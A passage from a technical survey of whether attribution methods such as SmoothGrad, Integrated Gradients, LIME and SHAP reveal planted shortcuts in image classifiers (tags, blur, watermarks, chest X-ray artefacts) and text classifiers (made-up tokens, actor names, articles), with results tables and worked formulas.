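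The results for blur are less reliable than those for the tag. SSIM compares fine texture, so a speckled heatmap that covers the right region could still have a low similarity to a smooth ideal. The paper's appendix also has a second table for blur on hands, apparently of the same comparison with the ideal, but its values are 0.70 for Gradient and 0.92 for Guided Backprop, while the main results are 0.21 and 0.13. The paper doesn't explain the difference. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite the study by Zhou and colleagues, which also found attribution methods ineffective for non-visible artefacts.

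### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Similarity scores may miss something that people would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They showed 200 participants a dog classifier's predictions and asked how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals.

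Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. In TCAV, a user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as floppy ears or a tag, and gets a score for how strongly a class depends on the concept. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Relying network, no warning | Relying network, warning |
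|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who were given both TCAV and a warning rejected the network that relied on the tag. TCAV has an advantage here, because someone has to choose the tag as a concept before TCAV can test for it. In Adebayo and colleagues' other experiments, TCAV scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not reveal that a network relied on a tag.

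Without a warning, SmoothGrad made participants less willing to recommend the network that relied on the confound. That network's median rating fell from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, while the normal network's stayed at 4. The warning changed neither of SmoothGrad's medians, which is surprising if the main obstacle is that users don't know what to look for.

About half of the participants had limited or no familiarity with machine learning, so the result may not hold for people who examine heatmaps for a living. The user study, like the rest of the paper, left out perturbation-based methods.

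### A classifier that reads the heatmaps

Cardozo and colleagues replied later the same year. They accepted that people may fail to find an unknown signal in an explanation, but asked whether the explanation contains the information at all. Their test replaces the person with a second classifier, which takes an explanation as input and predicts whether the explained network relies on a planted signal.

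The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) takes four steps:

1. Train 100 networks on data with the signal in one class and 100 on clean data, each from different starting weights, and confirm which ones rely on the signal.
2. Take new pictures, pair each with a randomly chosen network, and compute an explanation.
3. Train the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind.
4. Measure its accuracy on explanations of other pictures from the remaining 30 of each kind.

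That accuracy is the EDS, where 0.5 means that the classifier is guessing and 1 means that it can always tell the two kinds of network apart. Using many networks addresses the problem with CCM, because a difference that comes only from the starting weights does not help classify networks the classifier has never seen.

The idea comes from information theory. For the best possible classifier, the average loss in bits would be

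$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of network. It is 0 if their distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers often fall well short of the best possible one, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Accuracy has the same meaning for every type of explanation, whereas SSIM applies only to images.

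#### What the scores were

They trained networks to name the shape in pictures from two collections, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects). The signal was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole picture. Integrated Gradients was the only attribution method. The other two explanations were influential training pictures and concept extraction, which identifies the concepts that a network's hidden layers encode.

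| Pictures and signal | Integrated Gradients, all pictures | Same, signal's class without the signal | Same, other classes without the signal | Influential pictures, all | Concepts, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
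| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The second and third columns of scores are the important ones for unknown signals, because they come from pictures that don't contain the signal. On 3dshapes, the classifier used heatmaps of these pictures to recognise networks that relied on the signal, almost without error. The heatmaps of the two kinds of network were similar by SSIM, with a CCM of 0.81 to 0.85, and Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the signal in them.

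Noise is a non-visible confound in the sense that it isn't located in a particular region of the image. It lowered the score for Integrated Gradients on dSprites but barely changed it on 3dshapes, so we can't assume in general that heatmaps contain no trace of such signals.

#### What the classifier may be detecting

The 3dshapes scores are suspiciously good. For a task with hearts and ovals, Cardozo and colleagues also built ideal heatmaps that marked the stripe exactly when they should. These gave an EDS of 0.49 for pictures from the other class without the stripe, since an ideal heatmap marks the shape there for both kinds of network. Real heatmaps reached 1.00 on the corresponding 3dshapes pictures, so the classifier must have used some difference other than whether the heatmap marked the signal.

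Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes how a network processes unrelated classes. That is plausible, because a network that can recognise one class from a stripe has less need to learn the shape of objects in that class. But the two sets of networks also differ in whether their training data contained the signal at all, and the classifier could be detecting that difference. Training a third set of networks with the signal equally common in every class would separate the effect of exposure to the signal from the effect of relying on it.

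#### Why a user may be unable to copy the test

The second classifier learns from examples of both clean and relying networks, but the engineer with the knee X-rays has only one network. She would need to know the signal to train relying networks, and she would need data without it to train clean ones. If she had enough clean data, she could deploy a network trained on it and wouldn't need to diagnose the old one.

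The signal is unknown only in that it is missing from the picture. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of signal, so the results don't show that a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a network that relies on squares. They conclude that heatmaps can contain information about reliance that people cannot see, and they call for methods that extract it. EDS measures how much information there is but doesn't tell a user what the confound is.

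A later method, from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), does aim to show where the shortcut is. It divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution over a whole dataset, and compares the rankings of three models with permutation tests. It looks for differences in many pictures at once, but it also needs models to compare.

### Three confounds in chest X-rays

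Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested methods from both families on the same networks. The task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. They planted three confounds modelled on real artefacts:

- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
- bright vertical lines, as foreign material in the X-ray equipment can cause
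- a slanted obstruction that hides the lower part of the image

One study added a confound to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and to none of the others. The test images had the confound in the same proportion, so accuracy could not reveal that a model relied on it. The AUROC rose with this proportion and was almost perfect at 100%.

They applied five methods to a ResNet-50. Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM are gradient-based. LIME and SHAP's partition explainer are perturbation-based, and the partition explainer works by removing blocks of the image. Gifsplanation generates a version of the X-ray that the network would classify differently. They also tested Attri-Net, a separate network that produces a heatmap for each disease and then predicts the disease from that heatmap with a logistic regression.

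#### Confounder sensitivity and heatmap change

The main measure is confounder sensitivity. If $W$ is the set of pixels that the confound affects and $T$ is the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution, then

$$\text{CS} = \frac{|W \cap T|}{|W|}$$

A random heatmap would have a CS of about 0.1. CS does not penalize attribution outside the confound, because the network may also use the heart. A confound that covers more than 10% of the image can't reach a CS of 1, and one that covers 20% can reach at most 0.5, so scores for confounds of different sizes are not directly comparable.

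The second measure is the normalised cross-correlation between the heatmaps for the same X-ray with and without the confound. It should be low if the network relies on the confound, because the heatmap should change when the confound appears.

Both measures use at most 100 X-rays, and only those for which adding the confound reverses the prediction, which ensures that the confound matters for each one. Sun and colleagues expect a CS of 0 for the control networks, which were trained without confounds. But the confound changed those networks' predictions on the selected X-rays too, perhaps because it hid part of the heart, so a method that marked the confound on those X-rays would be right.

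#### Results

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. Both were highly sensitive to the confound, and their heatmaps changed when it appeared. SHAP did extremely well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM did poorly overall. Guided Backprop had similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained confounds. That fits its high false alarm scores in Adebayo and colleagues' study, though the selection of X-rays makes the similar sensitivity weaker evidence of a false alarm.

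Sun and colleagues explain SHAP's difficulty by the size of its blocks. As a rough illustration, suppose the X-ray is divided into a ten-by-ten grid of square blocks, so that the top 10% of pixels are ten blocks. A tag fits into one or two blocks. A line from top to bottom crosses ten, and three lines in different columns cross thirty, so even if SHAP's ten highest-ranked blocks all contained lines, CS could not exceed one third. Removing one block also leaves the rest of the line in place, so the network may still recognise it.

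In the example heatmaps, Attri-Net was the only method that showed the lines in a form a person could interpret. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing network and say that both methods can reliably identify faulty behaviour. "Reliably" is too strong for SHAP, because it had trouble with one of only three confounds. Sun and colleagues also have no scores for some networks at 100% contamination, because no prediction reversed. These are the networks one would expect to rely most on the confound.

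### Where both families miss the same signal

Only the chest X-ray study compares the families directly.

| | Adebayo and colleagues | Cardozo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM |
| Perturbation-based | none | none | LIME, SHAP |
| Localised signals | tag, stripes | square, stripe | tag, lines, obstruction |
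| Diffuse signals | background blur | noise | none |

Its result favours SHAP, but not perturbation-based methods in general, since LIME was not among the best. SHAP also did best in the bird experiment, but that experiment used the gradient-based version.

Older evidence favours gradient-based methods. A 2020 study by Adebayo and others, as described by Sun and colleagues, tested methods including LIME and SHAP and found that many detected a planted background in pictures of birds and dogs. Adebayo and colleagues later chose their four gradient-based methods because these had ranked highest in that study. Backgrounds are larger than tags, so the better family of methods may depend on the confound, which the user doesn't know.

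The bright lines are the clearest case of the methods failing together. A user who compared SHAP with Grad-CAM on an X-ray containing these lines could find that neither clearly marked them, and might conclude from this agreement that the network relied on the heart.

Perturbation-based methods that use superpixels, such as LIME, may also have trouble with tags. When Adebayo and colleagues ran automatic segmentation on their pictures for another purpose, the tag got its own segment in only 25% of the examples. In the other pictures, LIME would score the tag together with whatever surrounds it. Segmentation did not isolate the stripes or the blur well either.

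No perturbation-based method appears in the blur experiment, but a small model shows how both families can miss a blurred background. Let

$$f = s + 3b$$

where $s$ is how much the animal looks like a dog and $b$ is 1 if the background is blurred and 0 if it is sharp. A picture with $s = 2$ and a blurred background has a score of 5. Suppose the user follows Sarpong and Commey's advice and takes a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline, and suppose that blurring reduces $s$ to 0.

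Occlusion replaces the background with its blurred copy. The background was already blurred, so almost nothing changes and the background's attribution is about 0. In Integrated Gradients, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is also about 0 throughout the background. Both methods give the animal an attribution of 2 and the background 0.

The two families agree completely, and Attr% on the animal is 100%. Yet a sharp background would lower the score by 3, which is more than the animal contributes. The user could discover this by filling the background with a sharp patch from another picture, but would have little reason to prefer that filling unless they already suspected the blur.

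## Planted words in text classifiers

Text avoids some of the difficulties of images. Its features are words, or pieces of words called tokens, so a planted word is a separate feature that a method can isolate without superpixels. Words also have no brightness or edges to attract attribution.

A network looks up each word in a table to get its embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. A gradient-based method therefore produces several hundred derivatives per word, which the user has to combine into one score. Common choices are the length of the gradient vector, the average of its entries, and its dot product with the embedding (Gradient×Input). Derivatives with opposite signs cancel out in the average but not in the length.

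Text has no obvious equivalent of an all-black image. As a baseline, people use a vector of zeros, the token that pads short texts, or a token that stands for a hidden or unknown word.

### Three kinds of planted shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested how much these choices matter. They used three collections of English texts: SST2 (sentences from film reviews, 20 tokens on average), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments). They enlarged each by 20% with copies of existing texts, into which they inserted made-up tokens that determined the label whatever the text said. Call two of these tokens A and B. The shortcuts were:

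- Single token: A means label 0 and B means label 1.
- Token in context: A or B determines the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
- Ordered pair: A and B are both present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single made-up tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would carry no information about the label.

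The researchers trained two kinds of network on each mixture: an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million parameters. Every network trained on a mixture scored at least 99.7% on new texts with the shortcut, while networks trained on the original texts scored 50% on them. As with the reassigned labels on the bird pictures, only the planted tokens can explain the difference.

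This check is conclusive for the single token but not for the pairs. Every test text for the token in context contains the third token, so a network could score 100% without using the third token. The lone tokens in the training data make this less likely, but the reported accuracies don't show whether they prevented it. A method that marks only one token of a pair may therefore have correctly identified what the network uses.

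### How often each method ranked the shortcut first

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of a method's top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. For the single-token shortcut, precision is how often a method ranked that token first.

| Method | LSTM, SST2 | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, Toxicity | BERT, SST2 | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Toxicity |
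|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown or hidden word as baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
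| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The division of methods into families explains little here. LIME, the only perturbation-based method, is also the only method that did well in every column. But for BERT, the length of the gradient did as well as LIME, and on SST2 the two must have ranked the same word first in at least about 97% of the texts. Gradient×Input uses the same gradient, yet it missed the shortcut in most of those texts.

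The average ranks suggest why. On IMDB, Gradient×Input put the planted token first in 59% of BERT's texts, yet its average rank was 106. In the other 41%, the average rank must therefore have been about

$$\frac{106 - 0.59}{0.41} \approx 257$$

For the LSTM, a random ranking gave the token an average rank of 120, so the texts have about 240 tokens. BERT splits some words into pieces, which makes its texts somewhat longer, so a rank of 257 is close to the bottom. The researchers ranked tokens by signed score, so the lowest-ranked tokens are those a method scored as the strongest evidence against the predicted label. Gradient×Input apparently gave the planted token a large score in most texts but often got the sign wrong. Ranking by absolute score would probably have found the token far more often.

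The length of a gradient has no sign, so ranking words by it avoids this mistake. This may also explain the paper's opening example. For one SST2 sentence, the word "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length, the lowest by Gradient×Input and LIME, and a middle score by Integrated Gradients. If the lowest scores were strongly negative, three of the four methods agreed that the word mattered.

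#### Implementation choices

Some other details changed the results about as much as the choice of method. With the hidden-word baseline on BERT, explaining the label's probability instead of its raw score lowered the precision of Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.69 to 0.28 on Toxicity. Increasing the integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

LIME's precision for BERT on Toxicity rose from 0.67 with 100 altered texts to 0.98 with 1,000. Precision also depended on how LIME removed words. For the token-in-context shortcut on SST2 with BERT, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.63 when it deleted them. For the same shortcut on Toxicity with the LSTM, deletion did better, at 0.96 compared with 0.85 for replacement.

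#### Shortcuts with two tokens

A method that found one planted token did not necessarily find two. On the LSTM, Gradient×Input always found the single token, but its precision in the two-token case (token in context) was 0.76 on SST2 and 0.35 on IMDB.

The definitions of the methods don't explain this. Let $c$ be 1 if the third token is present and 0 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 for token B, −1 for token A and 0 for neither. A model that follows the rule exactly is

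$$f = c\,t$$

With $c = t = 1$ and a zero baseline, Gradient×Input and occlusion give each of the two tokens a score of 1, and Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each a score of 0.5. All four methods rank the two tokens equally, above every other word.

The trained networks either followed the rule less neatly or used only part of it. Gradient length on the LSTM had a precision of 0.50 to 0.56 on all six two-token tests, about what a method gets if it always finds only one of the two tokens. The LSTM probably used both tokens on the Toxicity texts with the token-in-context shortcut, because Integrated Gradients found them with a precision of 0.95 and LIME with 0.96. On the IMDB texts with the same shortcut, no method exceeded 0.73, and the network may have relied mostly on one token.

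Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient for BERT, because its precision there was at least 0.87 in all nine tests. They examined only one training run of each network, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.41 for two ways of summarizing the same gradient is too large to dismiss.

Later work doesn't always follow this advice. *DBR* (2025), a method for training language models to depend less on shortcuts, finds the shortcut words with Integrated Gradients and a zero baseline. It scores each word by the length of its attribution vector, which avoids the problem of wrong signs. But it treats the highest-scoring words as shortcuts, and in a film review these could include "great", which a good classifier should use.

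### Preferences for certain words and positions

Bastings and colleagues report only the accuracy of the networks trained on the original texts, though these networks could also have served as a control for the attribution methods. A method that marked any unfamiliar token would also score well in their test, because the planted tokens never occur in ordinary text.

This is a realistic worry, because words can receive high attribution even when there is nothing to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, ten times each on three such datasets. The networks performed at chance because the labels were random. The researchers then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first.

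For ModernBERT, Gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while Integrated Gradients was less biased by position but chose full stops more often than commas. These biases are the closest equivalent in text to the salience of a bright watermark in an image.

However, the output of a network that has learned nothing useful may in fact depend most on the first token. Kamp and colleagues found that the preferences differed between training runs more than chance would explain, which suggests that part of the pattern comes from the individual network. One could separate the network's contribution from the attribution method's by replacing the first token and measuring how much the output changes.

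They also asked whether a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be wrong. The method whose choices differed most from the rest was also the furthest from an even spread. This mildly supports distrusting outliers, but the result is partly geometric. If most methods spread their choices fairly evenly, the one furthest from an even spread will also be far from them. But if most methods shared a preference for the first token, the outlier could be the one without that preference.

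### Actor names in film reviews

A control is easier to build when the planted word is an ordinary one. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The planted words were actors' names, with one name inserted into some positive reviews and another into some negative ones.

The network learned to rely on the planted names from very few examples. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, replacing the actor in positive reviews with the "negative" one lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the network misclassified every review whose actor was associated with the opposite sentiment.

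The attribution test used two versions of each of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the "negative" actor's name and one with a random name. A good method should score the planted name higher than the random one. A method that gives every name a high score would fail this test, although it would pass the one with made-up tokens.

LIME separated the planted names from the random ones better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, had about the same AUROC as LIME and a wider gap between the scores for planted and random names. It identifies attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, whose output favours one label, and traces that output back to the words it came from. Switching off these heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, so much of the shortcut depends on them. The researchers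 designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes planted names, so testing on planted names gives it an advantage.

The random names control well for salience but not for familiarity, because the planted name appeared repeatedly in the training data. A name that occurred equally often in positive and negative reviews would control for both.

The networks in these tests all have at most about 150 million parameters, which is small by current standards. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares LIME, occlusion, Gradient×Input and other methods on six larger language models and seven prompts. One of its measures is how far the model's score falls when the highest-ranked tokens are removed. Like other deletion tests, this measure can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate cue.

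### Attention on "a" and "the"

Many text networks contain an attention layer, which gives the words weights that add up to 1 and combines the words in those proportions. People often treat these weights as attributions, although they involve neither a gradient nor a perturbation.

Zhou and colleagues tested attention on planted words in 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

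They then made the articles in only one half of each review informative about the label and left those in the other half uninformative. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and all words other than articles received 75.4%. That leaves 12.6% for the uninformative articles, slightly more than the informative ones received.

One possible explanation is that the LSTM mixes information from surrounding words into each position before the attention layer weighs it. In "the beer", the LSTM's output at "beer" can therefore encode that the article was "the". Attention to "beer" may correctly show where the network picked up the label, but a user can't learn anything about articles from it.

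Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. In the simple version, nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. In the version with uninformative articles, they sometimes selected those too. The classifier sees only the selected words but does not necessarily use all of them.

### Agreement without a planted word

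*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) measured agreement among LIME and four gradient-based methods (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP) on five language tasks without planted words. It used Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, which takes the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order and rescales it to run from −1 to 1, so 0 means that the methods agree on half the pairs.

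The average correlation between methods was 0.27, which corresponds to about 63% of pairs in the same order. It was 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These averages exclude pairs of closely related methods, such as Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. Attention agreed less with the other methods, with an average correlation of 0.17.

Agreement within the gradient-based family fell most sharply. On SST2, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. For DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients agreed better with LIME (0.29) than with DeepLIFT.

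As with whole images, a low correlation can hide agreement about the planted feature. Suppose two methods both rank the planted word first in a text of $n$ words and order all the others at random. Of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the $n - 1$ that include the planted word match, and the others match half the time, so on average

$$\tau = \frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}$$

For 20 words this is 0.10, about the average for DistilBERT, even though the methods agree completely about the word that matters.

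Neely and colleagues criticize earlier papers for treating a new method's agreement with established ones as evidence that it described the model correctly. They object that one model can have several equally accurate rankings. For example, if two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, there may be no fact about which word is more important. They argue that a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar, unless one is known to be right.

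### Features inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, directly compared agreement with the effects of interventions. Their features are patterns inside GPT-2 Small rather than words. They extracted 32,768 of these features at one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites GPT-2's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from these features whether an SST2 sentence is positive.

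One probe was linear. On it, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input with a shared baseline gave identical scores, as the formulas require. The methods can differ on the other probe, a small neural network that took 116 of the features as inputs. Its rank correlations were 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and Gradient×Input. The SHAP scores for this probe came from DeepSHAP, so all three methods were gradient-based.

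To test the scores, the researchers changed features inside GPT-2 and measured how this shifted the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They either set a feature to zero (ablation) or added to it (steering). The table gives the rank correlations for steering at the last token, over the 116 features.

| Probe | Agreement among the three methods | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
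|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | 0.42 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.28 | −0.16 to −0.03 |

Agreement between methods did not predict causal effect. The methods agreed perfectly about the linear probe, but their scores were only weakly related to the size of a feature's effect and unrelated to its direction. In smaller samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

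The methods may not be flawed, because they explained the probe, whereas the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. A feature can be informative about sentiment, and so useful to a probe, even if GPT-2 does not use it to predict the next word.

The result for direction also has a simpler cause. The researchers averaged each feature's score over 2,000 sentences, with a baseline averaged over 100 others. For the linear probe, the result is

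$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ the feature's average in the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ its average in the 100. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference would be close to zero in large samples, and its sign is largely chance. The raw weights $w_j$ don't have this problem, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. Scores for single sentences did somewhat better than the averages on direction, but their correlation was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network among features active in the sentence.

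GPT-2 had no planted confound in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, so the study does not show whether agreement would be more informative about a dominant shortcut. In the closest test, they appended a short clause with a sentiment word to 100 neutral sentences. SHAP's scores separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUROC of 0.79. When they instead deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance.

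They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute. Most features are zero in most sentences, so a feature that the deletion has switched off is close to its baseline value and gets little attribution, as does the empty corner where a watermark used to be.

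## Cats and dogs with informative and uninformative watermarks

In their experiment with cats and dogs, Clark and colleagues included the control that the horse study lacked. They trained control networks on images in which the watermark appeared equally often in both classes. If a heatmap highlights the watermark because the network uses it as evidence of a dog, the control network's heatmap should highlight it much less.

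### The pictures and the networks

The three sets contain the same 9,600 pictures. The watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded set, on half of each class in the balanced set, and on no pictures in the clean set. Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks per set, all with the same small architecture of three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers.

The watermark is a Q-shaped logo with a line of text near the top of the picture. If $x$ is a pixel's original value, from 0 for black to 1 for white, its value under the watermark is

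$$x^{+} = 1 - m\,(1 - x)$$

with $m$ between 0.2 and 0.4. A black pixel becomes 0.6 to 0.8, and a white pixel stays white. The watermark therefore brightens the picture and adds sharp edges. It also reduces the contrast of the fur or background beneath it to between 20% and 40% of the original.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the watermark in a random position and with an inverted colour encoding. In a separate experiment, they changed the lightness of whole pictures. The table gives the AUROC of the networks trained on the confounded set in each case.

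| Experiment | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in a fixed position | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark in a random position | 91.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| Fixed position, inverted encoding | 92.2 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| Lightness | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |

In all four experiments, the confounded networks lose at least 12 points when the altered feature no longer predicts the label. The networks trained on balanced sets stay within about one point across the three kinds of test.

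#### An estimate of reliance from the AUROC scores

The drop of 13 points for the fixed watermark understates how much the confounded networks rely on it. AUROC, the share of dog–cat pairs in the right order, averages over four kinds of pair. Let $A_{10}$ be the share for a watermarked dog and a clean cat, $A_{01}$ the share for a clean dog and a watermarked cat, and $A_{11}$ and $A_{00}$ the shares when both or neither have a watermark. The two watermarked test sets mix these in different proportions:

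$$A_{\text{balanced}} = 0.25\,(A_{00} + A_{11} + A_{10} + A_{01})$$

$$A_{\text{confounded}} = 0.16\,A_{00} + 0.16\,A_{11} + 0.64\,A_{10} + 0.04\,A_{01}$$

The clean test set gives $A_{00}$. If pairs with two watermarks are as easy as pairs with none, so that $A_{11} = A_{00}$, the published scores determine the other two shares, though Clark and colleagues do not calculate them.

| Training set | Watermarked dog, clean cat | Clean dog, watermarked cat |
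|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 98% | 45% |
| Balanced | 88% | 87% |
| Clean | 82% | 87% |

The confounded networks rank a watermarked dog above a clean cat almost every time, but they do worse than chance when only the cat has the watermark. Which animal has the watermark makes almost no difference to the balanced networks. (If pairs with two watermarks are five points harder than pairs with none, the first column rises by 1 point and the second by 4, so the contrast remains.) An attribution method that measured reliance on the watermark as a whole should therefore separate the two groups of networks easily.

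### What the hypotheses predict

Clark and colleagues measured attribution to the watermark with RIW, which is 1 when watermark pixels score no higher than the average pixel. They measured it over the same 1,983 pixels in two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They set out a null hypothesis and four explanations for a high RIW.

| Hypothesis | Predicted RIW |
|---|---|
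| Informativeness | Much higher for confounded networks than for the others, and similar whether or not the picture has a watermark |
| Suppression | Much higher for balanced networks than for clean-trained ones, and probably a little lower than for confounded ones |
| Outliers | High only when clean-trained networks see a watermark |
| Salience | Much higher with a watermark than without, whatever the training |
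| Null | None of these patterns, or several at once |

Under the informativeness hypothesis, RIW should be similar with and without the watermark, because the absence of a watermark from a fixed position is as informative as its presence. Methods with an all-black baseline can't be expected to meet this prediction because they give a missing watermark little or no score, as in the linear model with two baselines. If the prediction fails, the reason may therefore be the baseline rather than what the network learned.

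Salience predicts a higher RIW when a watermark is present, but a correct measure of a confounded network's reliance on the watermark should also rise when it appears. Comparing the confounded and balanced networks separates these two explanations.

### Attribution to the watermark

The researchers applied Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. The table gives the mean RIW for pictures of cats. Watermarked pictures of dogs had somewhat lower values.

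| Training set | Watermark in test picture | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | yes | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | yes | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Clean | yes | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Confounded | no | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Balanced | no | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
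| Clean | no | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

Clark and colleagues summarise these results as an RIW near 2 with a watermark and near 1 without. For this watermark, an RIW of 2 corresponds to an Attr% of about 24%. With Integrated Gradients, the watermark's Attr% on cats is 23% for the confounded networks, 21% for the balanced ones and 30% for the clean-trained ones. The confounded networks rank a clean dog below a watermarked cat more than half the time, while the balanced networks are barely affected by the watermark, yet the watermark's share of attribution is only two percentage points higher for the confounded networks.

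The researchers also scored the pictures without any network. They used an edge filter that compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

$$\left| x_{\text{up}} + x_{\text{down}} + x_{\text{left}} + x_{\text{right}} - 4x \right|$$

The filter gives 0 in a uniform area and a large value at an edge. For cats, its RIW was 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without, close to the values that Integrated Gradients gave for the balanced networks. The pixel values themselves had an RIW of 1.40 with the watermark and 0.97 without.

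All five attribution methods rate watermark pixels as more important than average for every set of networks, but the methods are not independent. Clark and colleagues used the Captum software library for GradientSHAP, which by default takes five random samples and adds no noise, according to Captum's documentation. With a single all-zero baseline, this gives a rough estimate of Integrated Gradients, which also uses Captum's default baseline of zero. The nearly identical columns for these two methods are therefore expected. Ancona and colleagues' proof implies that LRP-ε should also be close to Gradient×Input in a network of this kind, so three of the five methods multiply a gradient by the pixel value.

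#### How much depends on training

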